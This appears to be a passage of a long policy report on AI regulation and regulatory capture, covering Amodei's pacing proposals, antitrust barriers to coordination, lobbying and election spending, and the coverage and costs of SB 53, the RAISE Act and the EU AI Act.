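| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to develop later ones | Only the leader, if "more capable" means better than all existing models; every frontier developer, if it means better than the company's own last model |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching safety and security | Whoever reaches each level first, and later developers too if the levels stay fixed |

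Parekh observes that the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train, which Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. But Altman's newer proposal differs from Amodei's. On the same day in November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which laboratories would raise only after proving their safeguards. Parekh notes that they specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

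Amodei does not want a general pause, which he thinks is infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence against negligence suits. The last two positions count against the charge that his company is seeking weak rules, because a company that wanted mild regulation would have good reason to ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits.

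None of this is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Cohen expects Democrats to try to regulate AI next year and President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful and thinks Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

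### Objections to the plan

David Sacks calls the November plan regulatory capture. In remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, he says a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use. This would be a strong objection to a law that covered every model, but it does not apply to a law limited to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt almost everyone who adapts a small model for a business.

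VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. This reply to Sacks creates a difficulty for Amodei, because if small models are dangerous, exempting them from a law leaves the danger in place, and covering them imposes the costs that Sacks describes. Amodei's plan can be both safe and easy on small developers only if most of the danger comes from frontier models.

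In the Washington Examiner op-ed defending open-weight models, the consultant Eric Miller imagines the makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic could reach the market. He argues that, similarly, only rich companies could afford independent testing of AI, and businesses that now use open models would end up buying access from a company like Anthropic. Miller also recalls that Amodei told the Senate that open-source AI was going down a "very dangerous path".

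Anthropic replies, in a statement Willison quotes, that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In August Amodei supported testing such models only when they approach the frontier. This would exempt Miller's small firms, but not necessarily a large open-weight developer. The June essay says the government should be able to reverse the release of a dangerous model. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, a regulator who required this would have to forbid open release of the strongest models, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

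Karpf objects to letting companies design their own oversight. He thinks Amodei is sincere but says all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since the government would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic pays its staff so well that an evaluator on a much lower salary would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects that, without state enforcement, the relationship between evaluators and AI companies would resemble the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after the accounting firm had approved its books.

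Karpf is mistaken that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The June essay had already proposed letting the government block releases, and in November Amodei added that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", because one company that did not comply could endanger the public. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators, as bank regulators require their own inspectors. This answers Karpf's point about enforcement but not his point about salaries.

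Karpf's complaint about who drafts the rules is harder to answer. Timothy Noah shares it, and a company that writes the first draft of a bill can choose many of the details that Yandle's bootleggers care about. The length of the waiting period is one example. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic would not have to change anything if Congress chose 14 days, but would have to wait more than six times as long as it does now if Congress chose 90.

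Karpf would rather start with powers the state already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said that the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. One advantage of this approach is that the companies did not write that law. But much of this enforcement begins after someone has been hurt, and Mowshowitz argues that liability is vital but cannot prevent catastrophe on its own. Khan's approach is compatible with Amodei's as long as the new rules do not weaken the old ones.

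### Who would gain from a slower race

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei published his five principles. Karpf had pointed out in September that Anthropic was both winning the race and preparing for the sale. A company in that position might want everyone to slow down, because its best model would earn money for longer before the company had to pay for a replacement.

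Suppose a leader earns *r* a month after running costs and spends *F* on a new model every *T* months. Its monthly profit is

profit = r − F/T

If *r* is $5 billion, *F* is $20 billion and *T* is six months, the company's profit is about $1.7 billion a month. If a law lengthens *T* to eight months and nothing else changes, profit rises by half, to $2.5 billion a month. The critics are therefore right that a slower race can increase the leader's profit.

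But something else probably would change, and if competitors used the extra time to catch up and take customers, the gain could disappear. In this example, a lasting fall in *r* of only about 17 percent, from $5 billion to about $4.2 billion, would bring profit back to where it started. Whether pacing helps the leader therefore depends on whether the law also slows its rivals.

The proposed speed limit could quickly shrink a leading laboratory's lead. Suppose a new model would double the speed of a laboratory's research, but the laboratory has to wait 90 days before using it for that purpose. In those 90 days it completes 90 days' worth of ordinary research when it could have completed 180. Making up the difference takes 45 days at double speed, so each new model sets the laboratory back 45 days. Amodei says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Two new models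 would erase a three-month lead if the law did not apply to the follower.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the new model made research only 10 percent faster, the leader would lose about eight days with each wait, and the same lead would last through ten new models. With a 14-day wait and a model that doubled the speed of research, the leader would lose a week each time. If the law also made the follower wait 90 days for each of its own new models, both would lose the same amount of time and the leader would stay ahead.

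In August, Amodei said that pacing would hurt the frontier laboratories and help their challengers, but in September he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These statements are compatible if he means that the leading laboratories would keep their positions relative to one another while smaller challengers gained on all of them. Even then, today's leaders would face less competition from one another.

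| | If the law slows only the most advanced model | If the law slows all frontier developers equally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Loses part of its lead with each new model | Keeps its lead and spends less on racing |
| Close followers | Catch up, until one takes the lead and has to slow down itself | Stay behind, but also spend less |
| Small firms that build on others' models | Can choose among more suppliers of similar quality | Wait longer for better models and have no more suppliers than before |
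| Open-weight developers | Narrow the gap, if they may still release their models | Narrow the gap while exempt, but may have to stop at a fixed capability level |
| Customers | Wait longer for the best model, but probably pay less for it | Wait longer, with less competition to keep prices down |

In both cases everyone also gains if the laboratories use the time to prevent a serious accident, though benefits such as medical discoveries would come later. The comparison assumes that small firms depend on frontier models. A firm whose current model is good enough for its work would hardly notice a slowdown.

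Open-weight developers are most at risk from fixed capability levels. Unlike companies that sell access to their models, they cannot meet a safety requirement by monitoring users, so the law might stop them at a level their larger rivals had passed a year earlier. If the levels rose with the frontier, open-weight developers could keep releasing more capable models, but people could then download models that regulators had recently considered dangerous.

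Amodei's claim that pacing helps challengers and open weights is most plausible for American companies and models. He puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. If American laboratories lost 45 days with each new model and produced two a year, while Chinese laboratories faced no similar limit, that lead would last two to four years. To protect it, Amodei would tighten export controls on chips, deny Chinese companies remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each measure has a security purpose but would also hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models.

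The plan would also affect chip makers. Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models, but now prefers limits on capability. Parekh notes that a compute limit would reduce demand for chips directly, while a capability limit might not. This makes the newer version less threatening to Nvidia and data-centre investors.

Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay, even though Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model until January at the earliest. Someone who suspects capture might infer that investors expect to profit from a slower race, but investors may equally have welcomed a lower risk of accidents. One morning's trading is too little evidence to separate these explanations or to establish who would benefit.

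The call for pacing has not visibly slowed Anthropic either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. That could mean Amodei wants restraint only for others, but one would also expect it if he is right that competition keeps any company from slowing down much on its own.

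### Why the laboratories cannot simply agree

Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. If every laboratory would like more time for safety work but fears losing customers, all of them may race even though none wants to. A binding agreement would solve the problem.

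Companies that want to raise prices face the same dilemma. They would all profit if they all charged more, but each can win customers by charging less, so they need an agreement to keep prices up. American antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay better products could be one. A safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its rule against competitive bidding protected public safety, and said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

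Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

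The subscribers can plausibly argue that such an agreement could hurt them, because they would pay the same price for a product that improved more slowly. Proving that an agreement exists will be harder. Courts do not usually infer one from similar behavior alone, and each executive could have reached the same view independently after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies may also campaign together for a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court decided that antitrust law did not forbid railroads to lobby jointly against the trucking industry, even though they hoped to damage a competitor. The laboratories therefore face less antitrust risk in asking Congress to slow them all down than in agreeing among themselves to do so.

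The laboratories' voluntary White House accord carries some antitrust risk, because a president's approval does not by itself exempt companies from the Sherman Act. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had together pushed up gasoline prices, although they said federal officials had known and approved. The level of risk depends on the accord's contents. A promise to let outsiders inspect safety practices restricts competition much less than a promise to hold back a model until everyone is ready.

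*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, includes antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies' safety talks should be exempt from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their preference makes sense because an exemption could also shelter conversations about prices or release dates. A release date affects both safety and profit. Regulators could instead issue guidance saying that they will not object if companies share the results of dangerous-capability tests, but may object if the companies agree on when to launch.

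That would be enough for exchanging safety research, but not for pacing, which requires companies to slow down together. Guidance also binds at most the agency that issues it, so private customers like the subscribers could still sue. A statute with a compulsory waiting period would remove the need for any agreement, because each company would be obeying the law. The antitrust problem therefore gives even a sincere laboratory a reason to lobby for legislation, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of capture for that kind of lobbying.

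## Who has influenced AI policy, and in which direction

Anthropic is one of many companies that lobby over AI, and most of the others have asked for fewer or weaker rules. Each company's influence is harder to establish, because much of the lobbying is private and a law can match a company's wishes for other reasons. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking people who work on AI policy, counting what journalists report, and reading what companies send to regulators.

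### Interviews, news reports and public comments

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

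| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example an interviewee gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
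| Media capture | 7 | Paying for articles and co-hosting events with news outlets |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. One interviewee complained that police and military uses of AI were ignored because attention went to generated text and images. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. Others worried that the companies' voluntary safety promises would become the starting point for legislation. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, since some voluntary promises are good.

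Interviewees worried about rules that served some public goals at the expense of others, as well as the weak or absent rules that most of them feared. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One thought AI developers had no reason to do it yet because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That no longer applies, since Anthropic's revenue is now tens of billions of dollars a year. The other made what is still a good argument, that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

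The former staffer described a milder way to burden competitors. A large company might ask the state to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while others have to catch up. Karpf makes the same complaint about Anthropic's proposals.

These are informed opinions about influence from a small sample that Wei and colleagues did not choose at random. They also predate most of the fights over particular bills. The study covers only influence by companies, not by foundations or campaign groups. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a think tank that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

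The AI Accountability Lab, at Trinity College Dublin, used news reports to study regulatory capture. Abeba Birhane and her co-authors listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to sponsoring conferences. Two people read each of 100 articles, noted which mechanisms appeared, and recorded any argument that seemed to justify them. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Forty-nine of the articles contained a justification, and the researchers sorted the justifications into 11 kinds. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

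None of the 11 is extinction risk. This counts against the view that fear of extinction is the industry's main political tool, especially because 26 of the articles date from the months around the first global AI summit, which Britain held in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier models. Extinction was then a prominent topic, and negotiators in Brussels were settling the AI Act.

The method may explain part of the absence. Annotators were looking for arguments that excused capture, so they might not have recorded a warning that came with a call for stricter rules. They might also have classed the warning as a mechanism, either "hyping technologies", which covers speculation about what AI can do, or "ethics washing", which covers companies that claim to protect safety without acting on it. The published counts do not separate talk of extinction from ordinary salesmanship in either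 category.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Seventy-five came from a search of Reuters coverage, and the researchers had collected the other 25 because they concerned capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those 25 but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The annotators also had to use a good deal of judgement. Before they discussed their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

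The 249 instances also include conduct that is not regulatory capture. Some of the most common entries are companies ignoring or misreading existing laws on privacy, copyright and competition, which is different from influencing what those laws say. Birhane and her co-authors state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, though they also call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

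American agencies usually have to invite written public comments before they issue a rule, and they often invite them when only gathering information. Some scholars fear that companies could gain control by submitting more technical material than officials can assess. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. After removing short comments and form letters, they used an AI model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

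Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.4 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites.

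This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with research, but less than it seems to, because comparing comments of equal length removes any advantage a company gains by writing more. In Tran and colleagues' statistical model, doubling a comment's length multiplied its expected citations by about 2.4. A business therefore had to write only about twice as much as a civil society group to supply the same number of sources. Some of the industry's evidence may also reach officials through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

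Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not produced one. Research on other subjects is mixed. Some studies found that business comments had a disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that cites nothing in its comment may still persuade an official in private.

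### Spending on lobbyists and elections

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41 million in the first half of 2026, 8 percent more than a year earlier. Four years before, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

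Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also gives figures for individual companies from April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of regulatory capture, spent about a third as much as Meta on lobbying. But Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in six months than in all of 2025, on subjects including export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards.

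These totals don't show what the companies wanted. Meta also lobbies about privacy and children's use of social media, and a disclosure does not show how much of the money was spent on AI or whether the lobbyist supported or opposed a rule. Adding up the figures for firms that usually oppose AI regulation would therefore overstate how much they spent opposing it.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups announce their aims. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,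 and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may still leave other donors' money free for campaigns.

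Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites a count from late June in which groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million. The campaign is therefore hard to describe as a wealthy industry against poorly funded reformers. AI companies or their executives backed both sides.

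The biggest fight was over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, ran in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent about $19 million supporting him, roughly $15 million of it from Public First. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI regulation and said he would not take his cues from either company.

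NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. The result is weak evidence of influence over policy. The winner, Lasher, was the favourite and had $10 million of support from a super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Voters also replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another.

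The spending may have been partly a signal to other politicians, which is how Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, described such campaigns to Rogelberg. One message is that anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry can expect an attack, while Public First wants to show that politicians who regulate it will have financial support. Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other legislators (Newsday, 2026). If he was right, the effect would be bills that were never introduced, which no one has found a way to count.

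AI super PACs had little visible success in the November elections. Stan reports that they spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole campaign. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Most of its other spending that autumn went to candidates in safe seats. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

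A super PAC can look powerful by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that uses this approach. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but it did so in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a candidate who is sure to win doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it may make that person more willing to take the donor's calls.

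### What the companies asked for

Companies' public positions on particular laws are a better guide than their spending to the direction in which they push policy, but Wei and colleagues note that many firms that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own AI company. Anthropic first asked legislators to let the state penalise developers only after a disaster or an imminent threat of one, and objected to a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators dropped the agency and restricted the state's power to sue developers that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed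 the bill.

Anthropic's amendments are one of the best-documented cases of a company changing an AI safety bill. They loosened the bill, so they do not suggest a firm using the strictest available rule to shut out competitors. It is less clear whether they amount to weak-rule capture. Someone who thought the original bill too rigid would say that Anthropic improved it, and because the bill was vetoed, neither version took effect.

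Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the more modest law that California passed in 2025, only days before the legislature's final vote. Meta lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Campaign groups had been promoting the bill for months, and Newsom had asked a group of academics for recommendations after his earlier veto. Anthropic's late endorsement is therefore poor evidence that it caused the law, although the company may have influenced the text earlier. SB 53 is still the best example for those who believe Anthropic is writing the rules, because it became law despite Meta's lobbying and OpenAI's request.

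Several of the companies that opposed these bills wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as supporters of this effort. Companies understandably prefer one set of rules to fifty. A national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, but the proposal that came closest to passing in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years without creating federal ones. Amodei publicly opposed it.

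The House of Representatives passed that proposal as part of a budget bill in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order could not repeal a state law, and Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law in 2026. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's election spending as an attempt to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them.

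Companies also worked to weaken the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues report that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. One interviewee described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, and the final law did not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

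The French developer Mistral, then a small challenger to the established firms, also fought the rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, lobbied for it. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of large general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament resisted, and the final act included binding duties, though Mistral and its allies won lighter ones for many open-source models.

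In 2025, independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a code of practice on how developers could meet those duties. The AI Accountability Lab relays a complaint that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. Developers that signed still had to assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

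This is some of the best evidence for the critical scholars' claim that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. Within the same document, addressing catastrophic risks stayed compulsory while addressing other harms became optional. This doesn't show that the industry arranged the change. Companies had also complained about the duties on catastrophic risk, and the experts in charge included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the statement on extinction and had his own reasons for putting such risks first.

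In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, wrote to the Commission asking it to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, which gave the companies much of what they had asked for. But the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were late, so the Commission had a reason to delay even without the letter.

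| Dispute | What the companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for a looser bill, then gave cautious support | Legislators loosened it and the governor vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Anthropic supported it; Meta lobbied against it; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | It became law |
| Ten-year ban on state rules | Several large technology companies supported it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate rejected it, and the president later ordered lawsuits against state laws |
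| EU duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI and Mistral wanted lighter rules | Binding duties, with exemptions for many open-source models |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | More than 40 companies wanted a two-year pause | The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months |

Companies that wanted weaker rules did badly when a whole legislature voted in public, and better when a governor, a president or the Commission decided. One office is easier to lobby than a hundred senators. But five disputes are too few to establish a pattern, and Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

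### Donors who fear catastrophe

Foundations and wealthy individuals who worry about existential risk have also influenced AI policy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Critics point to its funding of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Horizon fellows were working for senators and committees involved in AI legislation, and that critics believed the network was drawing attention away from present harms.

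Congressional offices have few technically trained staff, so a free expert is useful to them. That expert can influence which risks a senator hears about without recommending a bill. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this kind of agenda-setting, although they were talking about companies.

Companies pay for similar positions. Wei and colleagues cite another December 2023 *Politico* report, on congressional AI staff funded by firms such as Google and Microsoft. The former staffer they interviewed thought that more technical expertise sometimes made Congress less likely to pass the most extreme rules. An outside salary may therefore lead to stricter or looser policy, depending on whom the fellowship selects and what they believe.

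RAND is the clearest link between safety donors and an actual policy. *Politico* reported that RAND played a key part in drafting Biden's October 2023 executive order, and that it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work that included AI. The order required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, as people worried about catastrophe had recommended. Helping to draft an order is better evidence of influence than having a fellow in an office. But it is unclear what the order would have contained without RAND, since officials had already negotiated voluntary testing commitments with the companies that summer.

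The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in California. Open Philanthropy had given the center millions of dollars. These donor-funded advocates helped get a strict bill through the legislature despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the governor vetoed it.

A foundation is not part of the regulated industry, so it can capture AI policy on its own only under Dal Bó's broad definition. This distinction matters less when its donors also invest in the industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

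Some funders of AI safety advocacy have also invested in AI companies, which makes them both Baptists and bootleggers in Yandle's terms. It is reasonable to ask whether Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic affected his foundation's view of AI. But the foundation's grantees helped write SB 1047, and Anthropic asked legislators to loosen it. If the donors had been acting for Anthropic, the grantees and the company would probably have agreed on the bill from the start.

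Critics of the industry have donors too. The AI Accountability Lab receives money from the MacArthur Foundation and from organisations linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. If funding from a technology billionaire were enough to discredit AI policy research, it would discredit work on both sides.

### Which kind of capture the evidence supports

There is much more evidence of attempts at weak-rule capture than at entry-barrier capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta tried to stop SB 1047, several of the largest companies tried to override state laws, and others sought exemptions and delays in Europe. Most of the justifications in the news study are arguments against regulation. Anthropic is the main exception. The rules it asks for have become stricter since 2024, and a critic could call its draft federal bill an attempt at entry-barrier capture, but Congress has not enacted the bill.

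Carpenter and Moss would require more than attempts to influence policy as evidence of capture. The companies' intent is easy to show in these cases, because they stated what they wanted in letters. It is much harder to show that policy moved away from the public interest and that the companies caused the move.

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he did what OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked. He said the bill concentrated on the largest models and could miss dangerous smaller ones, while applying strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. Several members of Congress and prominent academics had also urged him to reject it, and he might have vetoed it even if no company had lobbied him. To establish that company lobbying changed his decision, an investigator would need evidence such as internal messages showing that he had planned to sign, or testimony from his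 staff about what changed his mind.

Amendments are easier to trace than vetoes because they change a text that can be compared with earlier versions. Researchers could mark the passages that changed in each draft of a bill and check them against the letters companies had sent beforehand. They could also compare changes that only companies wanted with changes that academics or campaigners had requested as well. Nobody has done this systematically for AI laws.

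Even a complete history of the drafts would not show agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts named most often. If companies have persuaded officials that regulation means losing to China, many proposals will never be drafted. Researchers could test for this by tracking what legislators say about AI before and after they meet companies or take on a funded fellow, and comparing them with similar colleagues who did neither. Legislators who already agree with a company are more likely to meet it, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would still be better evidence of cause than the amount spent on lobbying.

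## Whether safety rules keep smaller firms out

Even a law that no company lobbied for can drive small firms out of a market. Writing a safety policy or setting up a system for reporting accidents takes a similar amount of work at a small company and a large one, but the large company can spread the expense over more sales. It can then undercut its small rivals or put more money into its next model.

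Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a firm earning $20 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $20 billion. If the law exempts firms that earn less than $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and the smallest covered firm pays 0.4 percent. This is still 40 times the large firm's rate, but few companies would leave a market over 0.4 percent of their revenue.

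The closest published estimates concern other kinds of law. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general put the initial cost of complying with the state's consumer privacy act at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. The cost rose with size, but not in proportion. A firm with 10 employees would pay $5,000 per employee, compared with $2,000 per employee at a firm with 1,000. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to build the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring software, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

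Sastry and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Spending $2 million on compliance would add at most 2 percent to that, so the price of compute keeps out far more firms than the paperwork does. Outside audits or a required wait before release could cost much more.

### Whom the laws cover

| Law | Status | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
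| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and operators of large computing clusters | Safety protocol, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Developers that use over 10^26 operations to train a model, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million | Published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days |
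| RAISE Act, New York | Amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | The same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| AI Act, European Union | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data, and for the largest models risk assessment, incident reports and security |

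SB 53 exempts developers below its $500 million revenue threshold from only some of its duties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties as a developer, and neither does one that trains a model with less than 10^26 operations. A startup that uses more than that must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and let employees who work on safety report dangers without retaliation. But only developers above the revenue threshold have to write and follow a safety framework, and the act's civil penalties apply only to them.

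SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A small company whose software makes biased hiring decisions therefore has nothing to assess under this law.

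The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary it controls. An independent startup that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing qualifies for the exemption and avoids most of the costs, even if its models are as dangerous as an established firm's. SB 1047 would have covered that startup because the bill used training cost instead of revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that frontier rules should target large developers, not particular models or uses, but which challengers such rules exempt depends on how the legislature measures size.

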